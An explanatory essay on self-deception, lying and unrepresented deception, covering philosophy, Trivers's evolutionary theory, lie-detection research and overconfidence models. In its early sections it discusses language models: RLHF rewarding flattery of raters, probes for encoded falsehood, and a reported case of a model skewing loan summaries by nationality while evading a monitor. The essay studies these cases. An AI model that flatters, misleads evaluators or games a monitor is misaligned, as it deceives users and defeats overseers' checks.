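# Self-deception and whether a falsehood the speaker never represents fools evaluators better

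## What is the difference between lying, self-deception and misleading without knowing it?

People deceive themselves when they come to hold a false or slanted belief because it suits them, despite evidence they have or could easily get. Philosophers have long argued over how this is possible, and psychologists have tried to observe it. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a reason for it: a speaker who believes his own falsehood gives fewer signs of lying. Researchers now also apply the idea to artificial intelligence. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human approval of their answers. If a false answer wins approval, training will favour it, and nothing about this obviously requires the model to represent internally that the answer is false. This raises a question very like Trivers's, whether such a model would fool people better than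 one that lies.

A used-car seller tells a buyer, "This car is sound," when the gearbox is about to fail. He could have come to say this in at least five ways, and the buyer hears the same words in each. He may have heard the gearbox grinding and know the car is faulty. He may have left an inspection report unopened because he suspected what it said, and gradually come to believe the car is fine. He may call every car sound without caring whether it is. He may have paid a competent mechanic who missed the fault. Or he may be new and repeating the dealership's pitch, which earlier salesmen arrived at by keeping the lines that sold cars and dropping those that didn't.

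Two questions separate these sellers. Does anything in the speaker encode that the claim is false? And what explains why he makes it? ("Encode" is a deliberately weaker word than "know". It leaves room for information that a person holds without being aware of it, and for machines, which may not know anything.)

| The seller | Does he encode that the claim is false? | Why does he make the claim? |
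|---|---|---|
| Heard the grinding | Yes | He wants the buyer to believe it |
| Left the report unopened | Disputed | He believes it, and believes it because it suits him |
| Does not care | Perhaps, but it makes no difference to what he says | It helps the sale |
| Trusted the mechanic | No | An honest check gave the wrong result |
| Repeats the pitch | No | Earlier buyers responded to it |

The man who heard the grinding is a liar. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. By this definition, he lied even if the noise came from a loose heat shield and the car would have run for years. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner likewise sends his interrogators to the cemetery, thinking his comrade is hiding elsewhere,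 and the comrade turns out to be there. The seller who trusted his mechanic didn't lie, because he believed the false thing he said.

A slightly different notion, the represented falsehood, is more useful for comparing people with machines. It is a false claim from a speaker whose internal state encodes that the claim is false. This definition leaves out the intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine, and keeps the internal encoding, which one could in principle look for.

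The seller who doesn't care whether his claims are true is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, if only to avoid telling it. The indifferent seller's claims don't depend on what he believes, whether or not his beliefs are accurate. He may well have noticed the grinding, but he would have said the same thing if he hadn't.

The inherited pitch differs from an honest mistake in where its words came from, though the new salesman has no reason to doubt it. The mechanic was trying to find out about the gearbox. Mechanics both miss faults and report ones that aren't there, and a better mechanic would have changed what the seller said. Buyers' reactions, not inspections, selected the pitch, so its errors will tend to help sell cars, and it would be the same if every gearbox on the lot were failing. This report uses "unrepresented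 deception" for output that misleads systematically because rewards favoured such output, though nothing in the speaker encodes that it is false.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception from research on animal behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. A bluffing poker player acts because of what he expects his opponent to think. If the dog keeps whining when its audience is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence of a conditioned habit rather than a bluff. One could try the same test on the salesman. Philosophers disagree over whether he deceives anyone in the strict sense. Many hold that deception requires intent and use "mislead" for both intentional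 and unintentional cases, while others allow that one can deceive by accident.

### The two paradoxes of self-deception

The remaining case is the man with the unopened report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), the traditional approach models his condition on ordinary deception, in which A gets B to believe something that A knows is false. This model raises two puzzles when A and B are the same man.

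The static paradox concerns his state of mind. As deceiver he would have to believe the gearbox is failing, and as victim that it is fine. Holding both beliefs at once, in full awareness, looks impossible. The dynamic paradox concerns how he came to deceive himself. To fool himself on purpose he needs a plan, but such a plan tends to fail when the victim knows about it. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible, or even incoherent as an idea.

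Most have looked for a way out, and one is to divide the mind, sometimes between an earlier and a later self. An official destroys the records of her wrongdoing and forges a diary, expecting to forget doing so. A year later, under investigation, she reads the diary and sincerely believes herself innocent. She never holds both beliefs at once, and her plan succeeds because memory fades without anyone having to supervise it. This explains cases like hers, but most self-deception doesn't seem to take a year. A philosopher can persuade herself that her article is excellent while she is reading the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter.

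The mind can also be divided at a single moment. Amélie Rorty allowed for a fairly independent sub-agent with its own beliefs and intentions, while Donald Davidson required only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. On either view, the part of the seller that registers the failing gearbox is hidden from the part that talks to the buyer. He has a dual representation, meaning that his mind holds a true and a false version of the same fact, with only the false one available to speech. This resolves both paradoxes, but it assumes a hidden barrier that should ideally be supported by independent evidence.

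The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks the barrier is unnecessary because comparing self-deception with ordinary deception was a mistake. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) calls his position deflationary. He argues that wanting something to be true can bias how a person searches for and weighs evidence without the person intending it, and that this bias, known as motivated reasoning, is enough to explain ordinary cases of self-deception.

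Mele lists several forms that the bias can take, and the seller could show all of them. He blames the grinding on cold weather and so discounts evidence against the car. He takes the previous owner's reluctance to discuss the gearbox as a sign that there was nothing to discuss, and so counts evidence against the car in its favour. His attention drifts whenever the subject comes up. He leaves the report in the drawer but rings a friend who loves the make. He never believes that the gearbox is failing or plans to deceive himself, so there is no contradiction to explain and no plan that could be undermined.

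Mele offers four conditions which together suffice for entering self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence, or what seems to be relevant evidence, in a motivationally biased way.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, and by a normal route rather than some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

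A man who never opened the report may not meet the last condition, because the evidence he has might favour the car. Mele does not treat the condition as necessary, though some philosophers do. In his view, a seller whose wishes kept him away from readily available contrary evidence is still self-deceived, other things being equal. Richard Holton would call a seller wilfully ignorant if he would freely admit that he hasn't looked because he'd rather not know. That seller isn't mistaken about himself in the way a self-deceived seller is when he thinks he has weighed the matter fairly. Mele later added a condition to capture this mistake, that the person wrongly regards his reasoning as properly directed. He also added that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance he is wrong.

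One objection to the deflationary view is that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so the view has to explain why desire biases belief only sometimes. José Luis Bermúdez argues that an intention to deceive oneself would explain the difference. Mele replies that the bias depends on how bad each kind of error would be for the believer. If the seller's own daughter were going to drive the car, a false belief that it was sound would be very bad for him, and he would probably open the report. Bermúdez answers that even when the consequences of error favor the bias, self-deception needn't follow. That seems right, but it also seems true of most explanations of belief. Intentions have the same problem, because one still has to explain why the seller formed the intention about this car and not the last one.

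The other objection is that self-deceivers often behave as if they knew the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, ignores her teacher's email and feels a flash of dread at the thought of opening it. Critics say she must believe at some level that she is failing. Mele thinks suspicion is enough to explain this behavior, since a person can believe something and still suspect that it is false. Critics find suspicion too weak to explain the most conflicted cases, where everything a person does contradicts what she says. Some defenders of the deflationary view respond that a person who really believes the truth and merely says otherwise hardly seems deceived.

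Mele's account is the better default because it explains the ordinary cases with fewer assumptions. He claims only that nobody has produced convincing evidence of dual representation, not that it is impossible. So the answer to the first of the two questions can differ between self-deceivers. One may hold the whole truth without being able to access it, another may only suspect it, and a third may hold nothing that contradicts what he says.

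### What a language model encodes

A language model is a large network of numerical operations that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it behaves, until it predicts a vast body of writing well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes later. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices, typically by assuming that

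$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, either is equally likely to be preferred, and the wider the gap, the more certain the preference for the higher-scoring one. The developers then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

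Truth counts in that formula only so far as raters recognise and prefer it, so a pitch like the dealership's can still be rewarded. The essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* points out that training on human judgements rewards telling the judge what he wants to hear. It defines deception as something a model does knowingly, and it leaves open whether models of GPT-4's generation were sincere in their flattery, or whether "sincere" is too human a word for them.

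Doing better than guessing requires looking inside the model. As text passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, and they must contain whatever the model has computed about the current sentence. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as "this statement is false", from the activations. The simplest version multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

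Because of that gap, the word "belief" needs to be used carefully. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model can correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France because its internal states contain the information, without any of those states being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate, at least where the model is in a position to be, coherent across logically related statements, uniform in form across different subjects, and used by the model.

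*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes the behaviourist view that a model believes what it consistently answers when asked, whatever is happening inside it. This is sensible for many purposes, but it can't distinguish a liar from a sincere speaker, because it treats a consistent liar as believing the lie. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model becomes unreliable precisely when the model is keeping up a lie.

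They also found that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, not only what it says. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. When they instead gave it openly theatrical roles, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its real identity. A model may encode a falsehood in one conversation and not in the next, so the question has to be about what it encodes when it speaks.

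Working out why the claim is made can be just as hard. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under rewards that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or a reflex that training happened to reward, and the summaries look the same either way. Given how narrow the training was, Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex.

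"Belief" in a model is therefore a working term for information that the model both encodes and uses, and it doesn't imply experience or understanding. That use may not show in what the model claims. If the seller tells the buyer that the car is sound but takes the train to the coast rather than drive it there, what he knows about the gearbox is still affecting what he does.

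## Why would deceiving yourself help you deceive others?

A seller who knows that a car's gearbox is failing has to keep that knowledge out of his face, his voice and his answers. Trivers suggested that he would do better not to know, or at least not to be conscious of it. He made the suggestion in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that if animals gain by deceiving each other, natural selection should favour animals that can spot deception. This should in turn favour deceivers who are unconscious of some of their own facts and motives, since they can't betray themselves by "the subtle signs of self-knowledge". In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) thinks that Trivers's sentence may hold more insight for its length than any other in the social sciences, but he also argues that psychologists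 apply the idea far too widely.

The idea conflicted with the assumption that evolution makes minds steadily more accurate. That assumption seems natural because an animal that misjudges where a predator is doesn't live long. In 1977 Time's *Why You Do What You Do*, an article on the new field of sociobiology, quoted Trivers calling it "a very naive view of mental evolution". The article also quoted the zoologist Richard Alexander, who thought selection had probably worked against people becoming conscious of their own selfish motives.

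Trivers (2000), in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, sees almost no prospect of a solitary organism gaining by misrepresenting reality to itself. Any benefit has to come from dealings with others, mainly those whose genetic interests differ from its own. In evolutionary terms, a relative's surviving offspring count partly as one's own, and count less the more distant the relation. Suppose a lie raises the liar's reproductive success by 1 unit and lowers the victim's by 3. If the victim is a full sibling, whose reproductive success counts for half, the liar's net result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and selection works against the lie. If the victim is a stranger, the liar's net gain is the full unit.

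Trivers also widened the list of things people might hide from themselves. They can deny that they are deceiving anyone, inflate their own qualities, tell themselves false stories about their intentions, or adopt a theory of society in which people like them deserve more. He allowed that deceiving others might be only one of several sources of self-deception.

### What the believer saves

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest version of the argument, which starts with the problems that lying creates for the liar. He may be nervous, or try too hard to seem calm, and the listener may notice. While talking, he has to remember two versions of events, keep the false one consistent with whatever the listener might already know, and watch for signs of doubt. If the truth comes out, people retaliate harder against someone who meant to cheat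 them than against someone who was honestly mistaken. A speaker who believes the falsehood has no guilty knowledge to give away, has only one story to remember, and can fairly claim to have acted in good faith.

The fourth advantage doesn't depend on any particular lie. People who overrate themselves show more confidence than their abilities justify, and other people reward confidence when they choose leaders, partners and allies. Kurzban (2012), reviewing Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, calls the underlying mechanism "belief copying", in which one individual's false belief produces the same belief in another. For example, two animals may compete for a piece of food, each ready to back off if it thinks the other is stronger. An animal that overestimates its own strength may lead its rival to overestimate it too, and so get the food without a fight.

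Von Hippel and Trivers appeal to splits between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled mental processes to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Whether such splits leave a true version of the fact in storage is a separate question. How much the speaker benefits depends on what other people can detect and punish.

That payoff can be written down. The version below is an illustration, with invented numbers, and it is simpler than anything in the literature. Suppose that a deceptive claim brings the speaker a gain *B* if the listener accepts it. A listener catches a liar with probability *d*<sub>L</sub> and then imposes a punishment *P*<sub>L</sub>. For a self-deceived speaker the corresponding figures are *d*<sub>S</sub> and *P*<sub>S</sub>. The self-deceived speaker also pays a cost *C*, because he goes on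 to act on a belief that is false. On average the liar gets

$$(1 - d_L)B - d_L P_L$$

and the self-deceived speaker gets

$$(1 - d_S)B - d_S P_S - C.$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that self-deception pays better than lying when

$$(d_L - d_S)B + d_L P_L - d_S P_S > C.$$

Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the seller, and the punishment is 20 for a lie and 5 for a sincere falsehood. The buyer catches a liar 30% of the time and a self-deceived seller 20% of the time, and acting on the false belief loses the seller 3. On average, self-deception then gains the seller 1 from extra sales and lowers the expected punishment from 6 to 1. The total gain is 6, twice what the seller loses by acting on the false belief.

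| What differs between liar and believer | *d*<sub>L</sub> | *d*<sub>S</sub> | *P*<sub>L</sub> | *P*<sub>S</sub> | Left side (cost is 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and punishment | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Detection only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Punishment only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If listeners catch believers as often as liars and punish them as hard, the left side is zero, and any harm from self-deception makes it a net loss. With these numbers, the lower detection rate alone would only offset that harm, while lighter punishment alone would outweigh it. This matters because Trivers's 1976 sentence was about detection, which has turned out to be the weakest part of the theory.

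The inequality leaves out two of the four advantages. Including the effort of lying would add a term to the left side, and including the believer's extra confidence would raise his gain above the liar's. The inequality also compares only two ways of deceiving. In the first row the liar averages 1 and the self-deceived seller 4, so if an honest sale at a lower price brings in 5, both would do better to tell the truth. An evolutionary explanation of self-deception has to show that it did better than honesty as well as lying.

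### How well do people catch liars?

Few experts on lie detection accepted the first premise. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers offer no evidence that people are good lie detectors, and that the available research contradicts them. (He also points out that someone who believes his own story isn't lying. That is correct on the traditional definition, but it does the argument no harm. The theory needs the buyer to end up with a false belief that benefits the seller, whatever one calls the process.)

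The standard figure for how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), in which Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 206 reports covering more than 24,000 judges. In a typical experiment, people watch or listen to strangers and judge which ones are lying. The judges, who had no special training or equipment, were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

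Liars behave much like everyone else. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat tenser, gave less detail and told less convincing stories. They also corrected themselves and admitted memory lapses less often than honest people. But many behaviours had little or no connection with lying, including avoiding the listener's gaze, which people in many countries name as a sign of lying. The typical cue differed between liars and truth-tellers by about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen liar would show the cue more strongly than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 53% of the time.

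In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Bond compared the behaviour that makes people suspicious with the behaviour that actually goes with lying. They concluded that judges do badly mainly because the cues to lying are faint, and less because they look for the wrong signs. Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019) that even these faint cues may be exaggerated, because small studies that happen to find a difference are more likely to be published.

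These results can be put into the inequality, with some caution, since a judge in a laboratory is only guessing and the speaker suffers nothing from a wrong guess. The best that self-deception could do is to make a speaker look exactly like an honest one. Judges in these experiments called 47% of liars deceptive, and 39% of honest speakers. So the largest detection advantage that self-deception could bring is 8 percentage points. When the two punishments are equal, at some value *P*, the left side simplifies to

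$$(d_L - d_S)(B + P),$$

and with a gap of 0.08 the gain and the punishment together must be at least 12.5 times the cost of the false belief. In the running example they come to 30, the left side is 2.4 and the cost is 3. Self-deception would lose narrowly. That is not a refutation, because higher stakes would reverse it, but the advantage is much smaller than the theory's admirers tend to assume.

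Von Hippel and Trivers knew these findings but thought the experiments underestimated how well people detect lies in ordinary life. In most experiments, the judge is a stranger who doesn't know how the speaker normally behaves. The judge can seldom ask questions. Little usually depends on whether the lie succeeds, so the liar has no reason to be nervous. Vrij called their reasons for setting the evidence aside unconvincing, but they kept their position in their reply to the commentaries, *Reflections on Self-Deception* (2011), and concluded that none of the objections called for a major change to the theory.

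The point about stakes has some support. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to lying were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed and when the lie covered a transgression. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed tend to look deceptive. A self-deceived seller who needs the commission may look shifty while sincerely calling the car sound. High stakes would then raise *d*<sub>S</sub> along with *d*<sub>L</sub>, and only the difference between them supports the theory.

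Knowing the speaker can also either help or hinder you in spotting a lie. A friend knows how the speaker usually talks and may know enough about their week to notice a contradiction. But a friend is also inclined to trust the speaker, and in Bond and DePaulo's data people judged those they were dealing with as more honest than outside observers did.

Questioning looks more promising. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Vrij and others, who developed interview methods meant to make lying harder, such as asking people to tell their story in reverse order. Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank pooled the results in *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (2017) and reported 71% accuracy with these methods against 56% with standard ones. Timothy Levine and colleagues re-examined that analysis and disputed the size of the improvement. If even part of the improvement is real, a skilled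 questioner can bring out differences between liars and truth-tellers that a passive observer can't see, and von Hippel and Trivers were right that laboratory studies had removed something important. But our ancestors were not trained interviewers, so these results are a weak basis for an account of human evolution.

Alternatively, people may register lies without realising it. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) note that groups depend on trust, so openly doubting an honest colleague does damage. They propose that lies reliably produce unconscious reactions in the listener's brain, body and indirect judgements, such as how much he likes the speaker. They think he becomes aware of the lie only when missing it would be worse than showing distrust. If they are right, asking people "Is she lying?" is the wrong way to measure whether they detect lies, and people may like liars less without being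 able to say why.

This would rescue the first premise, but the evidence is disputed. Marc-André Reinhard and colleagues (2013) reported experiments in which people detected lies better when a distracting task had kept them from thinking the matter over. Chris Street and Miguel Vadillo later argued, in *Can the Unconscious Boost Lie-Detection Accuracy?* (2016), that such findings replicate poorly and that the studies often fail to rule out conscious thought. Unconscious detection can also easily look impressive when it is scored on a different scale. The 54% figure is a percentage of correct answers, while a faint difference in liking or skin temperature may sound more sensitive without helping anyone tell liars from truth-tellers any better.

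Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, sees a difficulty even if people do detect lies well. She argues that the evolutionary motive for the theory undermines the claim that self-deception is easy and frequent. One way to explain the problem is that the deceiver has the same abilities as his audience, so if selection has made people good at noticing self-serving nonsense, they ought to notice their own. Defenders can answer that people detect lies through cues like a strained voice, and nobody has to listen to his own voice to persuade himself that his rejected article was good. This reply works for demeanour but less well for implausible arguments, which the person making them is well placed to inspect.

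### How people really find out

All of this concerns catching a liar while he talks. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and how they found out. Hardly any had relied only on the liar's behavior at the time. Most had learned the truth later, often much later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. The students may have forgotten times when a tone of voice first made them suspicious, and they could not recall lies they never discovered. Still, the result fits the laboratory findings and most people's experience.

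Self-deception could also help by reducing the punishment after a falsehood is discovered. If the gearbox fails a month after the sale, the buyer finds out that the claim was false whether the seller lied or believed it. For discoveries of this kind, *d*<sub>L</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub> are about equal, so the left side of the inequality reduces to *d*(*P*<sub>L</sub> − *P*<sub>S</sub>), the chance of discovery times the difference in punishment. In the running example this is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, still well above the cost. The argument can therefore hold even if people are bad at detecting lies, as long as they punish sincere speakers less.

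A self-deceived seller gets a lighter penalty only if victims can tell that he believed what he said. Any liar who is caught will say he believed it too, and if the victim can't tell the difference, he gets the same lighter penalty. The believer has an advantage here because knowledge leaves evidence. A seller who heard the grinding may have mentioned it to a colleague, priced a replacement or topped up the gearbox with thick oil to quieten it. A seller who persuaded himself early on would have done none of this. But victims may not be lenient with someone who could easily have found out the truth. Courts in several countries treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning the truth as if he had known it, so for a seller with an unopened inspection report in his drawer, *P*<sub>S</sub> might be closer to 20 than to 5.

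The claim about mental effort has stronger support than the claim about cues, but it supports the theory less than one might expect. *Lying Takes Time* (2017), by Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues, pooled 114 studies in which people answered simple questions on a computer, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Lying slowed their answers by about one standard deviation, even after a correction for unpublished results, which is roughly ten times the size of the typical cue that DePaulo and colleagues found. But the delays are fractions of a second, averaged over many answers, and a buyer on a forecourt can't measure them. Lying seems to take effort that listeners mostly can't see. That effort leaves the liar less attention for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't necessarily get him caught.

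Self-deception can also take effort. Someone who leaves a letter unopened so as not to learn what it says has to keep avoiding it, while a liar who has told the same story a hundred times may barely have to think. Self-deception probably saves the most effort when the falsehood is new and complicated and the questioning is close, but a sincere belief is also hardest to form quickly then.

A small advantage in avoiding detection can grow when there are many listeners. Suppose each listener has a 10% chance of catching a liar and a 5% chance of catching a believer, and that they judge independently. With one listener, the gap is 5 percentage points. With five, at least one will catch the liar 41% of the time and the believer 23% of the time, a gap of 18 points. The theory therefore predicts more self-deception before crowds, and before listeners with the knowledge and motive to check. But this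 growth depends on low detection rates. At the laboratory rates of 47% and 39%, at least one of five listeners would call either speaker a liar more than 90% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to about 4, so believing the falsehood would help the speaker very little.

### The cost of acting on a false belief

The term *C* deserves as much attention as the detection rates, because a false belief persists after the conversation and can affect other decisions. The seller who has convinced himself that the car is sound may offer a warranty, turn down a low bid he should have accepted, or lend the car to his daughter. Kurzban remarks that Trivers's book gives these harms little place in its theory but describes them at length in its examples, such as the 1982 crash of Air Florida Flight 90, whose pilot underestimated the danger of ice on the wings. Kurzban suggests that minds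 may have evolved to adopt false beliefs because those beliefs were persuasive in ancestral conditions, and that the same habit can be disastrous in modern ones.

Humphrey (2011) identifies a less obvious drawback in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*. People understand others partly by knowing themselves, so someone unaware of his own deceit is likely to lose insight into the deceit of others and become easier to cheat. If Humphrey is right, self-deception makes a person better at deceiving others but worse at detecting their deceit.

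Pinker makes the most general argument against false belief. Natural selection acts on beliefs only through the behaviour they produce, and when more than one decision uses a piece of information, it is better to keep the information accurate and change the decision rule. Suppose a man checks the thermometer every morning and always dresses too warmly. He could change his rule about when to wear a sweater, or he could set the thermometer to read five degrees too high. If he changes the thermometer, he will dress correctly, but on a night when it reads 35°F and the temperature is really 30, he will leave his potted plants outside and they will freeze.

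He applies this to the popular idea that people are overoptimistic because optimism motivates them. If a venture worth attempting has a 35% chance of success, a person who acts only when he thinks the chance is above 50% will attempt it only if he overestimates the chance, say at 70%. A person who acts whenever the chance is above 30% will attempt it while seeing the odds accurately. If success gains 7 and failure loses 3, the break-even chance is 30%, and both people gain 0.5 on average (0.35 × 7 − 0.65 × 3). But if someone then offers them an even-money bet on success, the accurate person declines, while the deluded person accepts, expecting to gain 0.4 per unit staked but losing 0.3 on average.

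Pinker accepts Trivers's theory only where there is an audience to fool. He also wants to reserve the word "self-deception" for cases of dual representation, and he doubts that many of the usual examples qualify. Kurzban agrees that Trivers applied the term too broadly. For example, Trivers counted young children's preference for playing with members of their own group as self-deception, but it isn't clear what truth the children are keeping from themselves or whom they are fooling.

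The seller could also lie well by keeping an accurate belief and changing his rule from "say what you believe about the car" to "say that the car is sound, and say it warmly". If he could control every sign that listeners use and leave no evidence of what he knew, Pinker's argument would count against self-deception in front of an audience too. An audience is an exception only because speakers can't control some signs of belief, so the case for the exception is no stronger than the evidence that they can't.

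The false belief would also do less harm if it did not last. A person might lose access to the truth while he is persuading others and recover it afterwards, when he needs it to decide whether to let his daughter drive. That would answer much of the objection, but it would be hard for memory to work this way, because the truth would have to stay out of reach during cross-examination, when questions are most likely to bring it back.

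### Explanations that don't need an audience

People also deceive themselves when nobody is listening. A patient puts off opening a test result, and a writer working alone decides that his third draft is brilliant. Trivers can say that these people are preparing for a later audience, or that a habit which evolved for persuasion carries over into private life. Other researchers think that persuading others was never the main purpose of self-deception.

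McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, set three strict conditions for claiming that evolution favoured a false belief. The belief must have been systematically useful, not just useful once by luck. The behaviour must not come from a cautious policy that requires no false belief, since a walker can jump back from every curved stick without thinking that each one is a snake. And the belief must have been useful in itself, rather than a by-product of a system that was useful for other reasons. They concluded that, of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, people's mildly inflated views of themselves and their prospects, met all three conditions.

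This puts them in direct disagreement with Pinker, who thinks overoptimism is the very case that fails. If optimism works only by getting people to attempt things, a bolder decision rule would have the same effect without the false belief, and Pinker is right. But a hopeful outlook might also act on the body directly, for instance by lowering stress during an illness, and no choice the patient makes can substitute for that. Pinker could still ask why evolution didn't adjust the stress response and leave the belief alone. The best general answer is that evolution modifies what already exists and doesn't always find the tidy solution. He calls this kind of answer a just-so story, understandably, since it would excuse nearly any defect.

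The by-product view holds that self-deception has no function. Van Leeuwen (2007), in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, takes his title from a comparison by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. When a dome rests on rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels appear between them. These spaces are a by-product of the arches, though artists have decorated them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them. For Van Leeuwen, self-deception is likewise a by-product of other features of human thought. People attend to what interests them, stop searching when they have an answer they are content with, and don't rebuild their whole view of the world at the first contrary fact. These habits are sensible for a mind with limited time, but together, in someone who badly wants the car to be sound, they could produce the biased treatment of evidence that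 Mele described.

Van Leeuwen also argues, against Trivers, that it is usually useful to know the truths we have reason to hide from others. The seller hides the state of the gearbox because it affects the car's value, and he needs to know it for the same reason.

The by-product view is hard to tell apart from Trivers's. Suppose an experiment finds that people talk themselves into a falsehood more readily when they will be paid to persuade others of it. Both views fit this result, because the payment also gives people a reason to want the falsehood to be true, and ordinary wishful thinking would then push them towards believing it without any evolved strategy. A more revealing test keeps the payment fixed and varies how likely the listener is to catch a lie. If people deceive themselves more when the listener is better at catching lies, the by-product view does not readily account for the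 increase.

In a third account, self-deceivers are their own audience. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011) argue in *Protesting too much* that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort of deceiving people and the problem of making self-deceptive speech credible. They propose self-signalling, in which people say things to give themselves encouraging evidence about what sort of person they are, since they learn this partly by observing their own words and actions. For example, a man might tell himself every morning that he is over his ex-wife to give himself evidence that he is. This explains why such affirmations can sound like a ritual, and why self-deceivers often seem to claim more than they believe. Trivers's theory has trouble explaining that gap, because the benefits it predicts come from believing the falsehood, and someone who only half believes it could still give the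 truth away.

These accounts are compatible. Wishful thinking may have begun as a by-product and later proved useful in persuasion, and the same person may overrate his abilities to impress an employer and his health to ease his worries. A combination of explanations is more plausible than a single one for everything from boasting to denial, but it weakens any argument that Trivers's theory must be true simply because self-deception exists.

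### A model of overconfidence

Building a mathematical model of selection requires stating assumptions that can go unstated in a verbal argument. The best-known model in this area is by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). Two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it and loses nothing. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, so each relies on an estimate with random error. Individuals also inherit a bias about their own strength, which makes some overconfident and others underconfident. Each claims the resource if she thinks she is the stronger. Those who do well leave more descendants, which determines whether a bias spreads or dies out.

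Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the cost of fighting, and that unbiased self-assessment is stable only under limited conditions. A simplified calculation shows why. Take someone who thinks that she is about as strong as her rival, and assume that the rival will claim the resource half the time and that she would win half of any fights. If she claims, she averages

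$$\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}r - c\right) = \tfrac{3}{4}r - \tfrac{1}{2}c.$$

If the resource is worth 10 (*r*) and a fight does 6 worth of damage (*c*), her expected gain from claiming is 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, compared with nothing if she holds back. Because the rival may not contest the claim, it is worth making even when she is probably a little weaker. If she claims only when she thinks she is stronger, she claims too rarely, and overconfidence corrects this. When *r* is less than two thirds of *c*, her expected gain from claiming is negative, and she would do better to underrate herself.

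Johnson and Fowler's model shows when boldness is advantageous. It doesn't model Trivers's mechanism, though people often cite it in that connection, because nobody in it deceives anyone. A rival's estimate of an individual's strength doesn't depend on what that individual believes about herself. She gains because her inflated opinion makes her claim more often, and someone who judged her own strength accurately but claimed just as often would do equally well. Pinker's objection therefore applies here in full. The overconfidence is needed only because Johnson and Fowler fixed the decision rule and let the belief evolve. James Marshall and colleagues, in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013), criticised both this kind of model and the self-deception hypothesis for not separating biased beliefs from biased behaviour clearly enough.

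One could turn it into a model of belief copying by letting the rival's estimate of her strength rise with her own confidence. Bluffing would then help her, and sincere overconfidence would help her more if rivals could partly see through a bluff. But rivals evolve too. If everyone overstates her strength by about a tenth, selection will favour rivals who lower their estimates to match, and the usual amount of overconfidence will stop fooling anybody. An individual who then described her strength accurately would look weaker than she was. Self-deception could become universal in such a population without giving anyone an advantage, and acting on it would still harm everyone.

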